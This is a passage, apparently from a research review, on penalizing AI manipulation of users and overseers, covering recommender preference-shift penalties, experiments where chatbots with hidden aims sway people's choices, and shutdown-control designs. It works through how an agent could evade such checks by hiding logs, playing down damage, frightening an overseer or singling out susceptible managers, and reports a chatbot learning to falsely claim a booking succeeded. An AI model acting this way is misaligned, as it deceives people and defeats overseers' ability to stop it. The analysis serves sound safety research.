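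The researchers forecast the effects of a new recommender by simulating it before anyone uses it. The recommender offers a list, the network predicts the user's choice, the list and predicted choice go into the user's record, and the cycle repeats. The average over many runs is the forecast of the user's preferences.

The researchers penalize departures from two kinds of preference change they consider safe, rather than trying to define which changes are bad. In the first, the user simply keeps her initial preferences. In the second, her preferences develop as they would have if the system had shown her a random selection, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see everything on offer and had time to take it all in, but no such person exists. Earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users, so one network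 estimates each user's initial preferences from her later choices, and another simulates how a random feed would have changed them.

The penalty measures shifts by how much people value the items they pick:

score = E − λ₁(E − E₀) − λ₂(E − Eₙ)

E is what the items are worth to the user now, E₀ is what they would be worth with her initial tastes, and Eₙ is what they would be worth with her natural ones. (The paper's pseudocode adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward shifts.) Suppose a viewer's feed has led her to love poker videos. One such video is worth 5 points to her now but would be worth −3 with either her initial or her natural tastes. If both weights are one third, it scores −0.33. A cookery video worth 2 points in all three cases scores 2, so the recommender scores higher by showing her the cookery video.

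### The penalty in simulation

The researchers simulated users so that they could check the method against known preferences. Each user's taste and each item's content are directions on a circle, and a user values an item most when the two directions match. Users' tastes start near 130°. Their β is 1 at 80° and 0.25 at 270°, and recommenders gain by shifting users towards these two directions because users there pick what they like more reliably. Users drift towards tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one.

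With a random feed, users' tastes stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards one of the two attractive directions. A recommender trained for long-term engagement herded them towards the other. A greedy recommender, which considered only the next pick, did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers then trained both kinds with the penalty, giving E, E₀ and Eₙ equal weight and using the true user model throughout:

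| Recommender | Value with current tastes (E) | With initial tastes (E₀) | With natural tastes (Eₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Greedy, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. The distance from natural tastes, E − Eₙ, fell from 8.58 to 0.71. The distance from initial tastes fell from 7.57 to −0.93, so the items suited users' old tastes better than their current ones. A negative distance adds to the score, so a penalty based on this measure can become a bonus. The greedy recommender's results are harder to interpret because its engagement rose under the penalty. The researchers call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

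A designer with real users would have only a learned model of them. The researchers trained such a model on three quarters of 10,000 simulated records of ten picks each, then used it to train new long-term recommenders. The penalty still worked well when measured on the true users. It reduced the distance from natural tastes from 8.23 to 1.05, while engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48.

The learned model was much worse at measuring the shifts. For the unpenalized long-term recommender in the table, it estimated the distance from natural tastes at 3.53 instead of 8.58, missing more than half of the manipulation. For the penalized one, it estimated 1.54 instead of 0.71, which adds a false penalty. The estimated difference between the two recommenders was about a quarter of the true difference.

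The researchers stress that the learned model still ranked penalized recommenders above unpenalized ones on the sum of all three measures. But it ranked the two penalized recommenders in the wrong order. The one trained on the true users had a higher true total than the one trained on the learned model, 16.05 against 15.52, but the learned model gave them totals of 14.87 and 15.15. The difference is small, but it is the kind of error the optimizer's curse predicts, because the recommender trained on the learned model scored higher when that model was also used to evaluate it.

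### Where a wrong user model causes errors

When the researchers used the wrong noise levels in the choice model, the method still estimated preferences almost as well as exact calculation with full knowledge of the users. Larger errors made the estimates worse. A wrong choice model also predicted users' picks less accurately, which could help a designer notice the problem. But different preferences can sometimes lead to the same picks, and then prediction accuracy doesn't reveal the error.

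As with the robot of Milli and colleagues, it may not matter much if the assumed β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, since E, E₀ and Eₙ are all in the same inferred units. The error matters if the feed changes how noisy people's choices are. Suppose a viewer values documentaries 1 point more than quiz shows. With a β of 1, she picks the documentary 73% of the time. A new feed has clearer titles, which lower her β to 0.5, and she picks it 88% of the time. A designer who still assumes a β of 1 concludes that her preference has doubled, so the recommender gets a penalty for its clearer titles even though her preference hasn't changed. Now suppose instead that the new feed doubles her preference but also tires her, raising her β to 2. She picks the documentary 73% of the time, as she did with the old feed, so the designer misses the shift.

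A network trained on how past recommenders affected users' preferences may underestimate the effects of a new one. In the simulation, half of the records came from a recommender that showed a random selection 80% of the time, and the other half from one that chose each list at random from a set of narrower lists. Neither was optimized for engagement, which may be why the network underestimated the effects of a recommender that was. The researchers hope that real records would cover a greater variety of recommenders.

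A designer who assumes that tastes never change would miss every shift. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) found that the best policy for reducing harm is very different once the model allows preferences to change. A designer could also make the opposite mistake and blame the recommender for changes that would have happened anyway. If a viewer has a baby and starts watching videos about sleep, a model based only on her viewing history could lead the designer to penalize the recommender for her new interest.

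**The reference policy.** A random feed would rarely lead someone to discover that she loves opera, so a recommender that did could be wrongly penalized. The researchers accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes. Using initial preferences as the reference is even stricter. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that hold people to their past preferences will suit them less and less as the world changes.

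The reference can also make the penalty too small. If a random feed would draw some people into gambling, a recommender that does the same is not penalized for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, similarly consider no intervention an inadequate reference when people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They would choose the reference to suit the setting, and suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor.

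### Predicting behaviour without inferring preferences

The researchers mention that a designer could do without the choice model by predicting only what people will pick and measuring shifts in their picks. But the designer could then no longer calculate what an item would have been worth to someone with different tastes, which this penalty formula requires. Picks also depend on what is on offer, so a viewer whose feed contains only quiz shows will pick quiz shows regardless of her preferences.

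Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in one fixed situation, which solves the problem of changing lists. This comparison would still count the effect of clearer titles as a shift in preferences, because the viewer's picks have changed even though her taste hasn't.

These losses are smaller for shutdown because the manager has the same two options every evening, and the observed-decision penalty already works without an estimate of her values.

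### Later work on preferences that an AI can influence

Even a perfect user model might not be enough to define a good penalty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the designer knows exactly what people want and how an AI would change what they want. It compares eight objectives for the AI and finds that each either encourages unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical.

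In one example, Bob hates conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses 100 points by his current preferences, but it also turns him into an enthusiast, so each one after that gains 100. An AI that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Judging the AI by Bob's natural preferences would prevent this, but it fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek dreams of being a poet, never tries, and would hate the life if he did. An AI judged by his natural preferences pushes him to become a poet and makes him miserable. The 2022 penalty has the same weakness, since it gives the recommender credit for whatever people's natural preferences favour.

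Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the AI to change how preferences would naturally develop, but in most of their examples this only allows the AI to do nothing. Another rule requires the AI to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, and it often has the same result. This problem is easier to avoid with a shutdown penalty, which has to protect only one decision, than with a recommender, which can hardly show people anything without affecting their tastes.

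Kanwal and Tran would allow some influence but limit both the total shift in preferences and the shift at each step. But their formula compares average preferences under the AI with those under the reference policy, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. An agent could talk the practice manager out of stopping it on bad evenings and into stopping it on good ones without changing her average stop rate. The designer would have to compare her preferences for each kind of evening separately to catch this.

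Kanwal and Tran also propose that an AI must not make people's factual mistakes worse. That would rule out lying to the manager about the duplicates, though an agent could leave an existing mistake uncorrected and still comply. They offer a framework without experiments and leave open how large the limits should be.

Chatbots can also learn to change what people want when a request is hard to satisfy. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training.

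Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) also provide evidence from real users in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a study run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. Among those with personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. With no set topic it rose from 24.9% to 34.4%, and with non-personal topics it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%.

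The non-personal group provides a baseline that doesn't depend on a human model. People in this group also talked to ChatGPT every day, so it isn't a baseline for life without AI. The study also relied on what people said they would choose, and Shi and colleagues don't know whether the participants acted on those choices.

A shift of this kind doesn't have to result from manipulation, either. In two shorter experiments by the same team, people who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive than they had expected, including those who had asked for a human. Someone who finds a service better than expected has learned something about it. A penalty on every shift in preferences would count that learning as interference, just as some shutdown penalties punish an agent for an honest report.

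*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a control group in a similar way. One chatbot argued for stricter moral judgements and another for more lenient ones. Short conversations shifted people's views, and the paper suggests that people may not notice the influence.

### From recommendations to shutdown decisions

A designer could follow the same steps for shutdown: record the overseer's decisions, learn how she responds to messages, predict a new agent's effect before installing it, and penalize departures from a reference. The reference could be a plain report in a fixed format that the agent has no part in writing, instead of a random feed. The designer could also copy the researchers' test on simulated people by running a manipulative agent on simulated overseers. This would show how much of the agent's influence the learned model misses,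 which the designer can't check directly with real overseers.

The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. The simulated records contained 100,000 picks. A manager who makes one decision on each of 250 evenings a year would need 400 years to produce as many. A simpler model would need less data, but even estimating a stop rate of 12% to within 2 percentage points takes about 1,000 evenings, or four years, and the agent and the manager would both have to stay the same throughout. Pooling decisions from many managers would improve the estimate of the average, but it could hide the few who are unusually easy to persuade.

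Each mistake in a recommender's penalty also matters less than one in a shutdown penalty, where missing a single manipulation could keep a harmful agent running. A recommender chooses among thousands of videos, so small random errors in the penalty for each one can partly cancel out.

Shutdown decisions also depend on what the overseer believes about the facts, whereas the simulated users had beliefs only about what their feed would contain. The researchers expect that modeling real people, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, could require far more data, and more varied data. For shutdown, that data would have to include overseers' reactions to manipulative messages, which the designer could collect only by letting an agent manipulate some overseers.

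## Experiments on predicting and manipulating people's decisions

Two research teams have studied how people react to manipulation by letting an AI manipulate volunteers as they made everyday choices. Others have measured how well AI models predict what people choose. No one in these experiments had to decide whether to stop an AI, but the results give some idea of how large the errors in a shutdown penalty could be.

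### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people each discuss three hypothetical choices with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. About half made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the rest made emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options out of 10 before and after talking to the chatbot for at least ten turns.

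The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots, all of which had the person's personality test results. A neutral chatbot tried to help. A manipulative one secretly tried to steer the person towards a particular harmful option. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points for succeeding, 50 if the person chose another harmful option and none if they chose the good one. The third had the same secret aim and a list of 11 manipulation tactics from psychology, such as flattery and false urgency.

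| Chatbot | Financial choices: worse | Financial choices: better | Emotional choices: worse | Emotional choices: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

A change for the worse includes a switch from one harmful option to another. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral chatbot.)

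The ratings moved the same way. In financial decisions, the average rating of the option the manipulative chatbot promoted rose from 5.5 to 7.0, while that of the good option fell from 6.4 to 5.8. With the neutral chatbot, the good option's average rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2.

A secret aim was enough for a chatbot to shift people's ratings, and adding the list of tactics made no clear difference. The list seemed to strengthen the effect in financial decisions and weaken it in emotional ones, but neither difference between the two manipulative chatbots was statistically significant. The chatbot with the list relied more on associating the harmful option with pleasant feelings, much like the invented appeal about the receptionist, than on making things up. Only 3.9% of its replies about financial decisions and 1.9% of those about emotional ones contained fabricated information, so a rule against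 inventing evidence would have caught little of its manipulation.

Most people didn't notice the manipulation. In financial decisions, 87% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot called it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. A designer therefore can't count on overseers to report manipulation.

The table also shows why a penalty can't just count how many people change their minds. The neutral chatbot changed 60% of financial choices and the manipulative one changed 67%. If the baseline were each person's original choice, the neutral chatbot would incur almost as large a penalty as the manipulative one. If the baseline were what people chose after talking to the neutral chatbot, the manipulation would show up clearly as a 33-percentage-point increase in changes for the worse.

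The neutral chatbot is an imperfect baseline too. More than a quarter of financial choices got worse after people talked to it, and Sabour and colleagues suspect that it had biases of its own. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without a conversation.

### How often a model uses tactics and how far people move

A designer might prefer to penalize manipulative tactics, because a program can look for them in the AI's messages without predicting anyone's decisions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are influenced more when the AI uses more of these tactics. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

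The participants gave their views on a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. A third of them then read cards that argued for one side, while the others talked to the AI, which also argued for one side. In one version, the AI had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. In the other, it had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Afterwards, the participants gave their views again and could act on them, for example by donating part of their payment for the study.

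The first three rows below cover only people who initially disagreed with the side the cards or the AI argued for, and the last three cover everyone.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
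| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Compared with the cards, the AI told to use tactics multiplied the odds of changing sides by 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. It had less effect on what people did with their money, and only the differences in finance were significant. A penalty based on overseers' stated opinions could therefore overstate the AI's effect on their actions.

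The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. Another language model checked each of the AI's messages for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of messages from the AI told to use tactics and in 8.8% of messages from the AI with only a hidden goal. The two versions influenced people about equally, with no significant difference on any of the four outcomes measured for policy. A penalty for each message containing a tactic would still be more than three times as large for the version told to use tactics.

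Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear when people were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons. The model that counted the tactics was unreliable in hard cases, agreeing with ordinary human raters on only 57% of them. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples.

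Measuring how much people change their minds doesn't isolate manipulation, because honest arguments change minds too. Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring tactics and effects separately. A shutdown penalty based on tactics would punish failed attempts and miss manipulation that uses unlisted tactics, while one based on effects would punish persuasion that the overseer would welcome.

The health results also show that the penalty depends on the choice of baseline. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement or had no preference, 58% became much more favourable after reading the cards, but only 50% did so after talking to the AI with a hidden goal. A penalty that used the cards as its baseline would not penalise the AI for secretly promoting a product, because the cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, were more persuasive. A designer who uses a standard report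 as the baseline for an overseer's decisions should first check that the report doesn't itself bias those decisions.

### Differences between countries and kinds of decision

Results from one country may not hold in another. In the Gemini studies, people in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On policy and health, people in India were more likely to act on their final view, even though their existing views were less likely to have become stronger.

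These comparisons pool the people who read cards with those who talked to the AI. They show that people in different countries respond differently to the whole exercise, but not whether the AI itself has a larger effect in one country than in another.

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the manipulative chatbot had nearly the same effect on financial and emotional decisions. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it raised the share of choices that changed for the worse by 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to sway in financial decisions, but they also pool their groups. Across all three chatbots, 49.4% of financial choices and 32.2% of emotional ones changed for the worse. These figures include the neutral chatbot, with which financial choices also got worse more often than emotional ones.

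The observed-decision penalty can go wrong if overseers' habits differ between countries, even when manipulation works equally well everywhere. The model-only penalty can instead go wrong if the effect of a message differs between settings. If the Gemini results are a guide, a designer who measures that effect in financial choices and applies it to health choices would set the penalty far too high.

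### Models that expect people to be too rational

A designer could ask a language model what the overseer would have decided. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this using records of what people chose in 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that pays best on average, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers closer to people's real choices.

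Reasoning also increased the average squared error of the predicted probabilities for three of the four models tested with and without it. This matters because a penalty depends on an accurate stop rate, not just the right order of options. A designer who relied on a model that overestimates people's rationality would repeat the mistake of treating the hurried manager as a careful one, which led to both false penalties and unpenalized manipulation.

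A designer who checks the predictions might not catch this error, because people also expect one another to be rational and the designer may make the same mistake. GPT-4o's inferences about what people wanted, based on their choices, had a correlation of 0.97 with the inferences that other people drew from the same choices.

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. But there is evidence that part of the problem comes from how developers train chatbots. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models. One model in each pair was trained only to continue text, and the other was a version of it trained further to give responses that people approve of. They tested how well the models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games, such as bargaining over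 money. The model trained only to continue text predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

The result reversed when the players had no history with each other. The further-trained version won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-off games and 62 of 90 on lotteries. It also won most comparisons on the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, but lost its lead from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model what people think they should do, which is a poor guide to their behaviour once they start to bluff, retaliate or return favours. The study covered only models whose weights anyone can download, because companies rarely release the original versions of their other models.

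A practice manager who oversees the same agent every evening is in a repeated game. If the agent once damaged some files, she might stop it for the slightest reason over the next month. A chatbot that predicts her decisions as if she judged each evening separately would predict too few stops, and the agent could then talk her out of the stops it didn't predict without being penalized.

Having a model play the overseer could cause other errors. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people when a task concerned preferences, but often answered rationally when it concerned beliefs. A simulated overseer might therefore share the real one's dislike of interruptions but be much better at working out from a short log that something has gone wrong.

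### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Training a model on human decisions improves its predictions of those decisions. In the best-known example, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made Centaur by training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

The researchers tested Centaur on people it had not seen and then on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. The percentages below are the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made, calculated from the published error scores:

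| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions, a new subject | 19% | 15% | not tested |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks differ in the number of options and in how predictable people are. Even a perfect model would score well below 100%. If the practice manager stops the agent 73.1% of the time, a model that predicts this rate exactly scores 56%. A score in the fifties could therefore come from a perfect baseline or a poor one, and the designer would have to compare predicted and real stop rates to tell which.

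Centaur did better than its rivals in all these tests, but the tests mostly measured whether it could predict a person's next choice from her previous ones. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) also had it produce whole series of choices on its own. In one task, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. People notice after several attempts and switch, but in some runs Centaur never switched.

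A model can predict well overall and still fail this test. A model that always predicts a person will repeat her last choice is right on nearly every attempt but misses the one where she switches. If an overseer rarely stops the agent, such a model would be right almost every evening but would miss the evenings that matter, when the overseer does stop it.

In a second task, which was in its training data, Centaur's own choices didn't improve over time as people's did. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behaviour on that task, but they had measured total rewards and how much Centaur explored. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialized model was better than Centaur both at predicting people and at behaving like them.

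A shutdown baseline may require this harder kind of simulation. If the agent has already been influencing the manager for months, the designer has to simulate those months from the beginning without the agent, feeding the model's predictions back into it.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful on a task close to its training data, but predicts that they will be less useful on tasks further from that data and recommends using human participants for those. Deciding whether to stop an AI agent is probably very different from most of the 160 experiments in Centaur's training data.

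### From the average person to one overseer

A penalty concerns a particular overseer, who may be unlike the average person. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) studied whether a person's choices in one task help predict their choices in another. They collected decisions from 601 people, each of whom did several of 12 tasks, and used the data to train a smaller model in the style of Centaur.

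Giving the model a record of the same person's choices lowered its error score by 3% to 11%, depending on the type of task. Someone else's record helped less, so the model was using something specific to the person. But it beat the ordinary version on only 9 of the 12 tasks left out of its training, and never by more than 3%. In one task where Asano and colleagues compared the range of predicted behaviour with the real range, the prediction was too narrow. A designer using such a model could underestimate how unusual some overseers are.

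Personality tests are not much help either. Sabour and colleagues checked 27 characteristics and circumstances for each of two kinds of decision, financial and emotional. Lower self-esteem was associated with worse changes in financial decisions, and a weaker sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms was associated with worse changes in emotional ones. No other result was statistically significant, and with 54 checks, two or three should be significant by chance. The analysis also pooled people who used the neutral and manipulative chatbots, so it shows whose choices got worse in general but can't show who was easiest to manipulate. The researchers had excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them, which may have removed some of the most susceptible people.

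The average effect can then be badly misleading. Suppose ten dental practices each have their own manager, and a cheerful report lowers one manager's stop rate by 60 percentage points but has no effect on the other nine. The average effect is 6 points. A penalty based on this average wrongly penalizes the agent for 6 points of manipulation at each of the nine practices and leaves 54 points unpenalized at the tenth. An agent that can recognize the susceptible manager will send cheerful reports only to her, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out gullible users.

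A designer can look for such managers by testing each one separately, replacing the agent's report on randomly chosen evenings with a plain one written by someone else. If the agent's reports changed a manager's decisions as much as the manipulative chatbot changed financial choices, from 28% to 61%, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect after about 64 evenings. Detecting a drop in her stop rate from 12% to 7% with the same reliability would take more than 1,000 evenings, or over four years of work.

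## Constraints that require an alert overseer, and designs that avoid predicting one

Measuring how an overseer responds to an AI's messages can take years, so a designer may prefer a method that depends less on predicting her. One option replaces the penalty with a requirement that the AI leave her alert enough to stop it when necessary. Other designs try to remove the AI's reason to influence her, so nobody has to estimate what she would have decided.

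### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability as a combination of obedience, vigilance and caution. An obedient AI always shuts down itself and any helper programs it has created when ordered to. An overseer is vigilant if she orders a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it, judging by the information she has. She can order unnecessary shutdowns and still be vigilant. An AI is cautious if shutting it down does no harm on average. Without caution, the records agent could keep the only copy of tomorrow's appointments, and a vigilant manager would let it run because stopping it would do more damage than letting it continue.

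Carey and Everitt prove that an AI with this property is worth at least 0 to the overseer on average, where 0 is a neutral outcome. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant overseer orders a stop and an obedient AI stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Either way, the overseer does at least as well as if the AI had shut down, and caution means that shutting down is worth at least 0.

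In the chatbot example, one chatbot obeys the user's decision without influencing it, and is worth 0.5 to her on average. Another manipulates her into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It still shuts down when she would want it to, because it has worked out her values. But if all she wants is for the chatbot to obey her, it is worth −1 to her, and she would have been better off shutting it down.

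This is why Carey and Everitt prefer an AI that follows informed instructions to one that merely guesses correctly. They prove that an obedient AI with a vigilant overseer does at least as well as a shutdown even if her values change, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant. The guarantee requires her to be vigilant with probability one, because for any possible lapse there are some values under which it would be disastrous.

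The definition still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm from the manipulation, a vigilant overseer does not have to stop the AI.

### A requirement in place of a penalty

Carey and Everitt turn the definition into a method called constrained optimization. The AI maximizes its task reward, but only among courses of action that meet three conditions:

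P(the overseer is vigilant) = 1

P(the AI shuts down | someone orders it to) = 1

E[value to the overseer if the AI shuts down] ≥ 0

No amount of task reward can make up for breaking a condition, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight λ. The hard part is checking the first condition, because the designer has to consider everything the AI might do. In each case, the designer needs a human model to predict whether the overseer would order a stop, and has to know her values to determine whether she should.

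Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this is nearly circular. A designer who knew the overseer's values could build an AI to pursue them and would have much less need for her instructions. They therefore treat vigilance as a goal for other methods to work toward. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of her, the agent could explain the consequences of its plans, and tools that examine its inner workings could detect lies.

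The first condition also gives a strange result for an overseer who makes random mistakes. Suppose again that the records agent creates duplicates on one night in four, and that continuing is worth −4 to the manager on those nights and +4 on the others. Her β is 1. If the agent reports the duplicates, she stops it on 98.2% of the bad nights, and the 1.8% she misses break the condition. If the agent hides the log, her screen looks the same every night. Continuing is then worth +2 on average given what she can see, so no decision she makes breaks the condition.

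The condition rules out the agent that reports honestly and leaves the decision to the manager, but allows the one that hides the log. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. But they define vigilance relative to the information the overseer has, so their definition permits hiding the log here. Hiding it lowers the manager's average result from 2.9 points a night to 1.8.

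An honest agent could meet the condition by shutting itself down on bad nights, but the manager would then depend on the agent's judgement instead of her own. Alternatively, a designer could define vigilance by what an informed overseer would decide, as with the informed baseline, and allow a small error rate.

### When the estimate of vigilance is wrong

Suppose the designer requires the manager to stop the agent on at least 95% of the nights when continuing would be worse than stopping. Tonight, continuing is worth −2 to her.

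A larger β means more random decisions. If the overseer is hurried, with a β of 2, but the designer assumes she is careful, with a β of 0.5, the model overestimates her vigilance. It predicts a stop rate of 98.2%, so the agent meets the requirement, although her real stop rate is 73.1%. The agent can even play down the damage until it looks like −1.5. The predicted rate is then 95.3%, which still meets the requirement, but the real rate falls to 67.9%. A graded penalty would at least penalize this slightly, whereas the requirement imposes no penalty until the predicted rate falls to the limit.

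If she is careful and the designer assumes she is hurried, the constraint is too strict. Her real stop rate is 98.2%, but the model predicts 73.1%, so honestly reporting the damage does not meet the requirement. The agent has to avoid the damage, shut itself down or frighten her. Frightening her by making the loss look like 5.9 points instead of 2 would raise the predicted stop rate to 95%. This could be the agent's best choice, because the model still predicts a 5% chance that it will keep running and collect its task reward. Carey and Everitt accept that an AI might manipulate a person into being vigilant, as long as it does enough good to make up for the harm.

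A mistake about the overseer's values can make the requirement ineffective. If the designer wrongly thinks she doesn't mind duplicates, the model contains no nights on which she ought to stop the agent, so the agent can tell her anything without violating the requirement. The observed-decision penalty avoids this problem if the designer has measured how often she usually stops the agent.

Even a correct estimate may become too generous over time. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interruptible AI, people become less vigilant when monitoring a process that rarely requires them to act. They may also defer to a machine when it is wrong or override it when it is right. A manager who reliably stopped the agent in its first month might hardly look at the log by its twelfth, even if the agent had done nothing improper.

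An overseer needs more than attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also lists authority, skill, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation, as well as coordination when several people share the job. A practice manager who has to ask a partner before stopping anything may fail to stop a harmful agent even if she understands the risk. A model of her decisions that contains only her values and a noise parameter would leave out her lack of authority.

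### Making the AI indifferent to the order

Utility indifference, an older idea that Soares and colleagues also examined, compensates the AI for being shut down. The AI has a normal reward, R_N, and a shutdown reward, R_S, which is highest when it shuts down properly. Its score is:

R_N, if the overseer gives no shutdown order

R_S + E[R_N | no order] − E[R_S | order], if she gives one

The last two terms are the compensation, which raises the average score after an order to what the AI expects without one. In the example by Soares and colleagues, the finished task is worth 10 points and the programmers press the button half the time. With compensation, the AI expects 10 points whether or not they press it. Persuading them not to press it would lower the task's value to 9 points, and the AI would then expect only 9 either way, so it leaves them alone.

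The method doesn't need a baseline, but the condition "no order" still makes it depend on a human model. Suppose the merge is worth 10 points on easy nights and 2 on hard ones, and the two are equally common. If the manager's orders are unrelated to the difficulty, the agent expects 6 points. If the agent can get her to stop it on every hard night, all the nights without an order are easy, so the compensation gives it 10 points on hard nights too and it expects 10 overall. The agent therefore has a reason to frighten her into stopping it whenever the work is going badly, and it will use its model of her to find out how.

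Causal indifference removes this incentive. The AI plans for both instructions as if someone else had set them, regardless of anything it did:

score = E[R_N | do(no order)] + E[R_S | do(order)]

The symbol "do" means the instruction is fixed from outside, so it carries no information about how the work is going. In the example, the AI expects 6 points from the merge whether or not the merge frightens the manager. The formula doesn't contain the probability of an order, so a wrong β can't distort it. The second term also gives the AI a reason to remain able to shut down, for example by not creating helper programs that would ignore the order. Utility indifference doesn't give it that reason, because the AI acts at first as though no order could come.

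Carey and Everitt prove that either method can produce an AI with the properties they want, but only under the assumption that the overseer remains vigilant as long as the AI is indifferent to which order she gives. Neither method makes the AI keep her informed. An indifferent agent that finds duplicates gains nothing by reporting them, so it won't write the report if doing so takes any effort.

The failure is more active in the counterexample, where an AI can manipulate an overseer who is equally likely to want it shut down or left running. She always gives the order she wants unless the AI manipulates her, in which case she sometimes fails to order a shutdown she wants. Manipulation also earns the AI a small extra reward unrelated to her order.

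An AI using either method manipulates her to collect the extra reward and then obeys her. When this makes her miss a shutdown she wanted, she loses 4 points. Her average result is −0.25, so she would do better to shut the AI down every time. At the dental practice, the agent might tell everyone how disappointed the receptionist will be, because this gets staff to send in missing forms sooner. The message may also dissuade the manager from stopping the agent, but this doesn't affect the agent's score.

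Both methods avoid errors in predicting a decision because they do not measure influence. They therefore impose no false penalties, but they miss any manipulation that is useful to the AI for another reason.

### Ranked safety objectives

Nayebi's agent, which always waits for the overseer, has five objectives. In order of priority, it should defer to her, keep the switch working, make only true statements, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. Its score is a weighted sum of the five, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation.

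For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best strategy for such an agent is to wait, keep the switch working, tell no lies and have as little impact as possible. If the agent's objectives are learned imperfectly, the probability that it violates safety is at most:

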